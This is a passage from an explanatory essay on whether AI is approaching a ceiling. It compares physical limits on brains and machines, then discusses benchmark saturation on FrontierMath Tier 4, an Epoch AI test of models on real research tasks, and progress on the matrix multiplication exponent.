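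Even if each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits, the chip in the first row uses about 300,000 times the minimum energy. In principle, a device can get below Landauer's limit by computing without erasing anything. The limit on operations assumes that all of the kilogram's mass is available as energy for computing, which no practical machine could achieve. These bounds prove that a finite machine has some maximum, but they are so remote that we can learn little from them about foreseeable AI.

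Signal speed matters more in practice, because signals take longer to travel between distant parts of a very large machine. A nerve signal moving at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Light can travel 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be far larger than a brain before it had the same delays.

Brains are much closer to some of their limits. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the human brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. In a larger brain, signals have farther to travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40 percent. Wiring also takes up a growing share of a brain's volume as the brain gets larger.

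Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but random misfiring limits how thin their axons can be. An axon fires when ion channels, tiny valves in its surface, open and let charged particles through. Heat sometimes opens a channel at random. In an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, there are so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

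Several of these constraints don't carry over to machines. A data centre isn't limited by the size of a skull or the energy available from food, and a one-gigawatt site has as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each. Electrical and optical signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, without the thick axons that brains need for fast signalling. Heat, delay and noise still limit machines, and a few stray atoms can make very small transistors behave unpredictably. But engineers can switch to a new design instead of modifying an existing one, as evolution must.

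In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin expects brains to face diminishing returns rather than a hard limit comparable to the speed of light.

### Whether performance has levelled off

If AI were close to a general ceiling, successive models should improve less and less, even on tasks with plenty of room for improvement. The room matters because a benchmark cannot measure further progress once models score near its maximum. This happened with Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then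 declared the tier saturated.

A saturated benchmark is different from a saturated model, which has little storage to spare. Scores on Tier 4 will now level off even if models keep improving, because they can't exceed 100 percent. A model that can only just solve every problem on a test gets the same score as one that can solve far harder problems, and only a harder test could show the difference between them.

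Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested models on tasks from the group's own work, which left more room for improvement. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the group's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

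So a model can score high on benchmarks and still do poorly on real work. But because these tests took place at one point in time, they can't show whether progress has slowed. The shortfall also can't come from a limit that applies to every reasoner, because Epoch AI expects people to meet the standard that the models fell short of.

Even a long period without much progress would not prove that there is a ceiling. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell only from about 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371 in 2024, which could easily have looked like the approach to a limit, but it dropped to 2.25 in 2026. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) says that after perhaps 23 or 35 days without improvement, its author would have suspected that 2.25 was optimal. That guess would have been right, but the same reasoning would have been wrong at 2.371, and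 only the proof that 2.25 is optimal distinguishes the two cases.

The proof is evidence that AI has not levelled off at the human level in mathematics. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, one of the most famous conjectures in computer science. He also mentions Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859. Mathematics may suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, while people need time to judge research like Epoch AI's. Making models larger may bring diminishing returns, as it did for long additions, but developers can still improve training, give models better tools and let them compute for longer.
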